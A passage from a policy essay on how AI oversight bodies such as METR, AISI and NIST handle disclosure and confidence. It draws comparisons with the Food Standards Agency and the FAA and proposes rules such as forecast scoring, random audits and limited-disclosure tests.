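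Redaction can also bias the evidence that remains. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Evidence of exactly how AI accelerates research is useful to rivals for the same reason it alarms everyone else, so a company that redacted purely for commercial reasons could remove the strongest signs of danger and leave the weaker ones. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened here. METR kept control of its conclusions, so the redactions could not change them, but they could make them look less well supported than they were.

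Deeper access seems to make this problem worse. An evaluator who sees more secrets can reach a better-informed view but has to leave out more when explaining it. The October review drew on one internal report, and Anthropic redacted none of it. For the November assessment, METR's staff had what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access", and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

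Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic on 27 November for METR's full report, without redactions. The company's head in the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", but that the information was too commercially sensitive to share. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that Anthropic's reasons for not publishing the material did not justify refusing to show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

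A confidential copy would give the public a second opinion on METR's evidence, from a committee that has no stake in METR's reputation and chooses its own expert advisers. The public still could not check METR directly. The committee's agreement would add something only if it assessed the hidden evidence itself instead of repeating METR's summary.

### NIST's confidence in its standards

In the same week, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, expressed confidence without explaining it. NIST sets the US government's civilian encryption standards. On 30 November Anthropic published mathematical results, found by AI, on the type of problem that underlies NIST's newest "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to keep data safe even from a future quantum computer.

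On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". The only ground it gave was the assessment itself, and it did not provide technical details or describe how it had reached its view. In this case the public didn't have to rely on NIST's statement, because Anthropic had published the research. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers assessed the research and found it interesting but no threat to encryption in use.

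The more worrying findings were unpublished. On 2 December, three US security agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. The agencies added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Read strictly, this rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It would be consistent with an immediate threat to a few systems, or a threat to most of the internet in three years. The companies made a similar statement a few days later but still recommended a faster move to post-quantum encryption, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*.

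Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, points out that NIST's expression of confidence appears to cover only the published work. NIST named no algorithm that might be affected and did not seem to address the private disclosures. A hurried reader could easily think NIST was vouching for all of its standards, including the older ones that protect most of today's web traffic. The BSE Inquiry criticised this sort of true but incomplete reassurance.

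NIST did, however, tell organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to the new standards, starting with the systems at highest risk, and it called for an urgent review of how long the old ones would remain adequate. Britain's slaughterhouse workers received no comparable warning. People who follow NIST's advice will protect themselves even if they never learn the reason for it, so NIST left out the explanation but did not play down the need to act.

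Withholding the explanation still caused problems. Outsiders tried to work out the secret from small clues, much as Huy Duong had done with Ofqual's single slide. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms singled out in the government's guidance that a widely used kind of encryption might be open to attack by ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one NIST-approved method had been "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word in a special sense. Soghoian thinks the resulting panic could push organisations into hasty upgrades that take down important systems.

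NIST has lost cryptographers' trust before. In 2013, news reports suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, had tampered with NIST's standards. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) recounts that suspicion centred on a standard that NIST had adopted in 2006 and that cryptographers had distrusted from the beginning. In its *Cryptographic Standards Statement*, NIST promised that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". That promise addressed NIST's own intentions, but the suspicion was that the NSA had weakened the standard.

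Besides reassuring people, NIST strongly advised against using the suspect standard, reopened public review of three publications, and asked an outside committee to examine how it developed standards. NIST reports that the committee recommended hiring more cryptographers and adopting clearer procedures for openness. These were reasonable steps to regain trust, though NIST took them only after journalists had exposed the problem. Openness was much harder in 2026. Soghoian understands that the people who know about the private findings are sworn to secrecy. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at any future findings.

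### What could explain the silences

A confidence target is only one reason for an oversight body to keep quiet. Different pressures should produce different kinds of silence, which gives a rough way to tell them apart:

| Pressure | What it would lead a body to hold back | Closest match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence target | Anything alarming, even if it is neither secret nor dangerous to publish | The refusal missing from the Foreign Office's answer |
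| Commercial secrecy | Evidence, but not conclusions | The redactions in METR's November assessment |
| Security | Details that help attackers, but not advice on protection | The algorithms that NIST did not name |
| Dependence on access | Criticism of particular developers | AISI's aggregated results |
| Growth policy | Emphasis on problems that might slow the use of AI | The press release about "huge strides" |

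Commercial secrecy is the only one of these reasons that anyone has admitted. Anthropic gave it as the reason for its redactions, and METR's freedom to state alarming conclusions fits that explanation better than an attempt to keep the public calm. Security is the most likely reason for the silence about algorithms, since naming a weak one before people have replaced it would help attackers. The agency also told everyone to stop using its old standards quickly, which it probably wouldn't have done if it mainly wanted to preserve confidence in its standards.

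Outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access, which puts pressure on them, but the effects of that pressure are hard to find. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used free computing credits. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. By that standard no outside evaluator is fully independent, because none can inspect a company's internal data unless the company grants access. METR still criticised Anthropic's reports in May, October and November. It might have been harsher with guaranteed access, but nothing it published suggests so.

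Besides its connections to AI developers, METR lists a partnership with AISI, technical assistance to the EU's AI Office and membership of a consortium run by NIST. Agreement between these bodies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they worked separately, though the ties don't suggest dishonesty. METR gives wide ranges for its estimates and has repeatedly agreed that current risks were low, which is evidence against the idea that it exaggerates to attract donors.

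No published evidence in these cases shows that a confidence target made an AI oversight body understate risk, though the link is plausible in the British government's communications. A press office that shared Peter Kyle's view that the government had to inspire confidence might well have ended its release with "huge strides". But a government that wants economic growth from AI would choose the same words, and the release also mentions unlocking AI's "full potential". The wording could reflect either motive or both.

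AISI's and METR's publications are evidence against the link. Both bodies reported bad news about their own work that outsiders were unlikely to find, and stated how their measurements could be wrong. This evidence is biased because outsiders can count only the failures that a body admits. The Foreign Office's answer of 3 December would be a better place to look for proof. Officials usually draft such answers for ministers, and an earlier draft might show whether someone removed a sentence about Anthropic's refusal, and why, or whether nobody thought to include one.

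## Rules that make accurate reporting pay

An official drafting an answer like the Foreign Office's has little reason to include an awkward fact, because leaving it out carries no penalty and few readers will notice. Rules can reward the official for including it or make the omission easier to find, and other regulators have tried several such rules.

### Rewriting the objective

Parliament could start with the wording of the statute. Suppose the X-ray regulator is deciding whether to leave its own inadequate test out of the announcement. Three possible objectives treat that omission differently:

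| Objective | Effect of leaving out the inadequate test |
| --- | --- |
| Promote public confidence in approved systems | May serve the objective |
| Promote well-founded public confidence in approved systems | Conflicts with it only if the approvals are weaker than people think |
| Give the public accurate, usable information about how well approved systems and the regulator's own checks perform | Breaches it, even if confidence stays high |

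The second wording is better than the first, but the regulator would usually believe that its approvals are sound, so it could sincerely promote confidence in them. It would also have no duty to correct people who trust it too much. An auditor can enforce the third wording by comparing the regulator's files with what it published. But informing patients about a danger doesn't protect them from it, so this objective should rank below a duty to keep them safe.

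A better statute may not be enough. The Food Standards Agency (unrelated to the old financial regulator, also called the FSA) has had a sound main objective from the start. The UK Parliament's *Food Standards Act 1999* requires it to protect public health from risks in food and otherwise to protect consumers' interests. Yet according to the National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003), the first aim in the agency's targets for 2001–02 was to "measurably improve public confidence" in the food safety system, and the second was to cut food-borne illness. The agency also used survey results, particularly on the public's trust in it and awareness of it, as performance indicators. Anyone who removes public confidence from a statute's objectives therefore has to keep it out of the annual targets too.

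The confidence target seems to have skewed the agency's priorities. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that the agency had concentrated on work likely to secure public confidence and had not always given enough attention to value for money. Apart from leading an agency to understate risk, such a target may lead it to neglect useful work because the public wouldn't notice it.

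Steady trust would also be a poor objective for a minister to set. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models how trust in government AI and controversies about it affect each other. In this model, a system with high trust can be fragile and one with low trust can be stable. Trust that recovers after a scandal does not show that the system is fair or legitimate.

### Separating oversight from promotion

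During the BSE years, one ministry was responsible for both the beef industry and the safety of beef. Reviewers who had compared food policy bodies in seven countries argued in Times Higher Education's *Food feuds* that Britain had to separate consumer protection from the sponsorship of farming and industry, as Ireland and Sweden had done. According to the University of Reading, the government's 1998 White Paper proposed an agency independent of food producers and free to publish its findings. The agency opened in April 2000. It answers to Parliament through health ministers but can publish advice without their agreement.

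A 1997 report on setting up the agency, quoted in the University of Reading's *Food Law News* (1997), called for public confidence in the handling of food problems to be restored within three years, and said that a major effect on infections would take longer. Aiming to restore confidence first was defensible, because better procedures can deserve trust before they reduce illness, but it meant that the public would have to judge the agency by its procedures for several years.

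The early results were mixed. The National Audit Office reported that the share of people confident in the agency's role in protecting health rose from 50% in 2000 to 60% in 2002. But only a third thought its information was independent and unbiased, and more people thought it reflected the food industry's views (23%) than consumers' (19%). Salmonella levels in British chickens on sale fell from about 20% in 2000 to 5.8% by June 2001. The agency can't take all the credit for safer food, because outbreaks of food-borne illness in England and Wales declined over the whole period from 1992 to 2008, according to the *17-year review of foodborne outbreaks*.

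More recently, confidence in food safety has risen along with some infections. In a survey of 5,690 adults that ended in February 2025, 94% were confident that the food they bought was safe, the highest figure since the survey began in 2020 (Food Safety News' *FSA reports rise in consumer food safety confidence* (2025)). That September, the agency said that infections with Salmonella and Campylobacter, two bacteria that cause food poisoning, had crossed its warning thresholds (Food Safety News' *Salmonella and Campylobacter rise triggers FSA action* (2025)). Most meals are still safe, and the survey ended before the announcement, so the 94% may not have been wrong. But a minister who looked only at confidence would have missed the rise in infections.

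The Food Standards Agency (FSA) has at least been open about disappointing results. Food Safety News' *FSA probes why Campylobacter action hasn't decreased cases* (2025) reports that the agency asked why human infections had not followed the levels of Campylobacter on chickens in shops. Experts suggested eight explanations, including that the agency's target for chickens had been too lenient. The agency later published its experts' conclusion that no single hypothesis fully explained the rise in infections. A ministry that also had to help poultry farmers might have found this harder to publish, though one agency's record is not enough to prove this.

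The United States tried a smaller change. The 1958 law that created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required it both to regulate air safety and to promote aviation. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, critics said this dual mandate compromised safety (Lunken, *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*). That October, Congress passed a law with a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate". Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate that it would make safety paramount (Congressional Record, *Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization*).

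The negotiators who settled the final text had a more modest purpose. They wrote in their report to the U.S. Congress that they wanted to "address any public perceptions" that promoting aviation could conflict with safety, and that they did not intend the FAA to change its organisation or functions. The reform was thus largely meant to build public confidence. The U.S. Code (2011) made safety the highest priority but still listed "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics" among the matters the FAA had to consider.

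Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed both Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request, and Boeing employees authorised to do the FAA's work had failed to pass on safety concerns. In a draft staff survey, many FAA employees said that senior leaders cared more about helping industry. The report shows that pressure to help industry continued after the 1996 change in wording, but it cannot show whether oversight got better or worse, because Democratic staff wrote it and it covers only one aircraft.

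Britain moved food safety to a different organisation, with its own staff and different ministers, while Congress left the FAA with the same staff and the same dependence on Boeing's employees. A real separation is expensive. The Food Standards Agency employed 667 people and spent about £97 million a year by 2001–02, and a new AI regulator would have to compete with AI companies for experts.

### Making omissions easier to find

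In the earlier example, a body that cared only about confidence did better by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure was below about 31%. Publication rules can raise that chance. Suppose outsiders would expose a failure 20% of the time, and Parliament then appoints a reviewer to read a random quarter of the body's files. If the reviewer recognises the failure whenever it is in a file, the chance that it comes out rises to

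1 − (0.8 × 0.75) = 0.4.

Disclosure is now the better choice for the body. The reviewer would need to read only one file in seven, so the review can be cheap, provided the body can't predict which files the reviewer will choose. But staff may write less down if they know someone might read their files.

A fixed publication date stops officials from delaying a report until the problem is fixed or until a quiet news day, and makes a missing report obvious. But the time needed to gather evidence varies. In six cases that the National Audit Office examined, the Food Standards Agency took between 17 days and ten months to respond after identifying a safety issue. Sometimes it had to commission a survey or wait for bacteria to grow in a laboratory. So the rule should require an interim statement by a fixed date, explaining what the body is investigating and who may be at risk, and let the final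 findings wait until the evidence is ready.

Thresholds set in advance similarly limit officials' discretion. The Food Standards Agency has them for four pathogens, so it cannot decide after seeing the figures how large a rise deserves attention. Officials could still avoid a breach by raising the threshold. The agency updated its thresholds in March 2025, Food Safety News reports, but still announced breaches in September. It has also committed to lowering the thresholds if infections fall for a sustained period, which would make a later rise harder to overlook.

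A public error log would list each of an oversight body's mistakes, its effects, and who found it and when. If outsiders found most of them, the body's own checks are probably weak. But if ministers punish a body for having a long log, its staff will record fewer mistakes. The log should also include decisions not to investigate, because a regulator that never re-examined its past approvals would have no errors in them to record.

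Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Trust AI Regulation?* that evaluators of AI systems register their planned experiments in advance and later explain how they dealt with unexpected findings. Readers could then see whether a planned test had no published result. They also want a register of AI models, so that users can tell which evaluation applies to which system.

The Food Standards Agency has tried several rules of this kind. In January 1998 the government told Parliament that the agency would routinely publish the basis for its advice (Hansard (1998)). The agency's outgoing chairman, Sir John Krebs, wrote that its board had always discussed and decided food policy in public (Krebs (2005)). His last meeting had 1,800 online viewers. The agency now publishes the papers two weeks before each meeting, according to New Food's *Food we can trust*. Board members can still settle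 a difficult question privately beforehand, but this is harder when outsiders have already read the evidence.

It also matters who appoints the reviewer. Krebs's board commissioned its own five-year review from Baroness Dean and accepted all 22 of her recommendations. Most of the 125 organisations and individuals who commented thought the agency had lived up to its promises. The criticism about value for money came from the National Audit Office, which the agency had not chosen. Reviewers also need access to files. The 2021 review of the exam algorithms relied on public documents and meetings with the regulators.

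### Scoring forecasts

Files show what officials wrote, but not whether they stated the risk they really believed in. A suitable scoring rule gives them a reason to. Suppose a regulator believes that an event has probability p and publicly states a probability s. Once the outcome is known, a scorer squares the difference between s and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Low scores are good. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this score for weather forecasts in 1950. The regulator expects a score of

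p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s².

Multiplying out gives p − 2ps + s², which is the same as

p(1 − p) + (s − p)².

The regulator's statement, s, affects only the second part, which is zero if s equals p and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected score. If p is 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating either 0.1 or 0.5 gives 0.25. The rule therefore penalises overstating and understating p by the same amount equally.

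A similar rule that doesn't square the difference between the forecast and the outcome can reward dishonesty. A regulator that believes the risk is 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 if it reported 30%, but only 0.30 if it reported no risk.

The squared score also rewards a regulator for investigating, whereas a confidence target gives it a reason not to. Suppose a regulator thinks that each of its approved products has a 30% chance of a serious fault. If it investigates and finds that the risk is 5% for half of them and 55% for the rest, its expected score improves from 0.21 to about 0.15.

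Scoring a regulator's risk estimates for accuracy reduces the effect of a public confidence target but may not remove it. Suppose the regulator is judged by its Brier score, where lower is better, and stating a risk of s reduces public confidence by an amount it considers as bad as adding 0.2s to that score. It then does best by stating risks 10 percentage points lower than it believes, so it reports a 30% risk as 20% and any risk of 10% or less as zero.

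The score works poorly for rare events even without a confidence target. If a regulator believes that the risk of a disaster is 1% a year but states 0.1%, its expected score worsens by only 0.000081, or less than 1%. In any year without a disaster, the understated forecast scores better than the honest one. There is a 90% chance of ten years in a row without a disaster, after which the regulator that understated the risk tenfold will have a better record than an honest one.

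A logarithmic score helps somewhat, because it penalises forecasters heavily when something happens that they had called very unlikely. Understating the 1% risk makes the expected score about 25% worse. But the dishonest regulator still scores better in years without a disaster, so it will probably still look better after a decade. Scoring is more useful for events that happen often, such as serious faults in approved products. An outsider should choose the questions, since a body that chose its own could pick easy ones.

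### Making funding depend on a regulator's record

Alalawi and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to study when regulators have a reason to enforce rules. In this kind of model, people copy others who are doing better rather than calculate their best move. Each game has one user, one developer and one regulator. The user either trusts and adopts an AI system or doesn't. The developer either follows the safety rules or ignores them, and the regulator either enforces them or cuts corners.

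These are the main payoffs in the paper's numerical examples:

- A user gains 4 from a safe system. An unsafe one gives a smaller gain in some versions and a loss in others.
- A developer gains 4 if the user adopts the system. Following the rules costs it 0.5, and breaking them costs it 1.5 if the regulator enforces them.
- A regulator receives 4 in funding if the user adopts the system. Enforcement costs it 0.5 in one version and 5 in another, and punishing a developer costs 0.5 more.

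In the basic model, regulators' funding depends on AI adoption and not on how well they do their job, so enforcement only costs them money. They stop enforcing the rules, and developers stop following them. Users stop adopting unsafe AI if it harms them, but if it still benefits them a little, they go on using it and nobody makes it safe.

The government could reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. This can work for a while, but once every developer follows the rules, regulators have nobody to catch, so they stop enforcing. Developers then start breaking the rules again, and the cycle repeats.

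Alalawi and colleagues also consider users who know each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator is effective. The table shows what a regulator then gets when the developer follows the rules:

| Cost of enforcement | Whom users trust | Regulator enforces | Regulator cuts corners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Every regulator | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | Only effective regulators | 3.5 | 0 |
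| 5 | Every regulator | −1 | 4 |
| 5 | Only effective regulators | −1 | 0 |

When enforcement costs regulators little, these discerning users make it worthwhile, and the model reaches a state with effective regulation, safe AI and trust. According to the paper's formulas, if developers follow the rules, enforcement is worthwhile once more than one user in eight trusts conditionally. In practice, hospitals and other large buyers could do much of the work of assessing regulators for patients who can't.

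When enforcement is expensive, conditional trust fails. It can even reduce adoption, because users refuse unsafe systems that would still have given them some benefit. But the expensive case is extreme. Enforcement costs 5 and funding is only 4, so a regulator would lose money by enforcing even if every user rewarded it. The remedy is to make enforcement affordable, and the paper recommends that governments build their own capacity to assess AI and subsidise promising evaluators.

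The largest assumption is that users know which regulators are effective. Suppose instead that a regulator that cuts corners has a chance m of passing for an effective one, so it expects to receive 4m. If every user trusts conditionally, the regulator does better by enforcing as long as m is below 87.5% when enforcement costs 0.5, or below 25% when it costs 3. The more enforcement costs, the more accurate regulators' reputations have to be, and a regulator that understates its failures makes its own reputation less accurate.

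Later studies support some distrust, but their results differ on its effects. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as checking a partner less often. It finds that companies can shift growing risks onto users who trust them completely, and that making checks easier encourages trustworthy development. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the three-player game. In single-round games, conditional trust encouraged full trust and safe development when GPT-4o played, but produced low trust when Mistral Large did. Both models are now old, and their choices are weak evidence of how people or regulators would behave. The differing results are still a reason not to rely on discerning users alone.

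### Building distrust into institutions

Institutions can do some of the distrusting on the public's behalf. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from what the sociologist Piotr Sztompka called the paradox of democracy. Elections, courts and separate powers all assume that officials may be incompetent or corrupt, and these safeguards give people good reason to trust the government. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve principles into six for the people who oversee AI, including the doctors who use it and the auditors who check it. An AI oversight body could apply them like this:

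| Principle | Possible rule for an oversight body | Cost or difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justification | Show by testing that its inspectors catch faults | Tests of fairness can suggest more certainty than exists |
| Periodical mandates | Rotate the auditors assigned to each developer | New auditors know less about the system |
| Collective decisions | Have several people agree on a verdict | Groups can polarise or amplify their members' errors |
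| Limited competence of institutions | Let another body check its work and limit its powers | Power may move to a less capable body |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let people complain, appeal or sue | They need to know how the oversight failed |
| Transparency | Publish its methods and results | Ordinary people have to be able to understand them |

The first principle conflicts with the second. An auditor who works with one developer for years may start to protect a valuable client, but a newcomer may miss faults that an experienced auditor would find. Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of competence. A regulator could also rotate only some members of each team, so that someone on the team always knows the system.

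Collective decisions are useful only if the group is large enough and its members think independently. The draft EU AI Act that Laux examined required at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. A second person makes corruption harder, but Laux argues that it takes at least three people to improve accuracy by combining judgements.

Laux expects the six principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence. He argues from democratic theory and has not tested the principles together, so a government that adopts them should measure whether its inspectors catch more faults afterward.

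### When a body may hold something back

Full and immediate disclosure can do harm. It may help attackers, reveal companies' secrets, lead to lawsuits or cause panic. A body can often avoid these harms by limiting what it discloses, when, or to whom:

| Form of disclosure | What the body does | When it is justified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed | Fixes a date for publishing the full account | Publishing now would do more harm than waiting until that date |
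| Partial | Publishes its conclusions and advice, and says what kind of detail is missing | People can protect themselves without the missing details |
| Confidential | Gives the full evidence to an independent reviewer who may disagree in public | Publication would do lasting harm or stop people reporting faults, and secrecy doesn't leave anyone in danger |

Delaying publication is easiest to justify when attackers could exploit a flaw. Suppose a flaw lets them change the results of X-ray scans. If the regulator publishes the details, attackers will alter 40 scans before hospitals can disconnect the software. If it keeps quiet, the few attackers who already know about the flaw will alter five scans every two weeks until the developer repairs it. Secrecy does less harm only if the repair takes less than 16 weeks, so the regulator should set a deadline even if the developer asks for more time.

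Partial disclosure can protect a company's secrets, but the oversight body has to know what information people need in order to act. The 737 MAX shows what can happen when they don't get it. Its new flight-control software could push the plane's nose down, and pilots were largely unaware of it. The day before the first crash, a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use to regain control. The captain's written report left this out, according to the full report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The next day's crew faced the same problem without that information, and 189 people died. An oversight body should ask doctors or other users to read a shortened warning before publishing it. Such a warning rarely needs to include developers' secrets, and a confidential reviewer can check the evidence, as members of the British Parliament wanted to do with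 METR's redacted report.

Under a 1996 American law, the FAA may withhold safety information that people provide voluntarily if disclosure would discourage such reports, the information helps the FAA to improve safety, and withholding it is consistent with the FAA's safety duties. An AI regulator could use the same test for developers' reports of near misses. It should not be the only judge of whether withholding a report is consistent with its safety duties, because it may want to hide its own mistake. Confidentiality also does not guarantee candour. Boeing withheld from the FAA a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software's error, although federal guidelines assumed a response time of four seconds.

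Fear of lawsuits is a poor reason to hide a danger from the people it threatens, who may have a right to compensation. The law can protect reporting without excusing the fault. The 1996 aviation law required airlines to share a pilot's records with any airline that might hire the pilot. It protected airlines from being sued for sharing the records, with a narrow exception for information they knew was false. A similar rule for AI could stop claimants from using a developer's voluntary report as evidence in court, but let them sue over the fault if they could prove it with other evidence.

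Officials should be most suspicious of fear of panic as a reason for delay, because it is easy to confuse with a wish to protect confidence. Delay may be justified if people would abandon something they can't replace and a short wait would let the body offer an alternative. But openness about alarming possibilities does not always cause panic. Krebs writes that his agency was honest about the limits of the science when BSE might have infected sheep, and he believes this openness helped build confidence. He was judging his own agency, but its survey figures were rising at the time.

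The X-ray regulator's plan to wait six weeks for the repair would fail this test, because doctors can read the affected scans themselves and some patients need a second look now. The regulator could still withhold the software's code, and it could tell hospitals a few hours before the public so they could prepare for patients' calls. It would have no good reason to withhold the fact that its own testing was inadequate.
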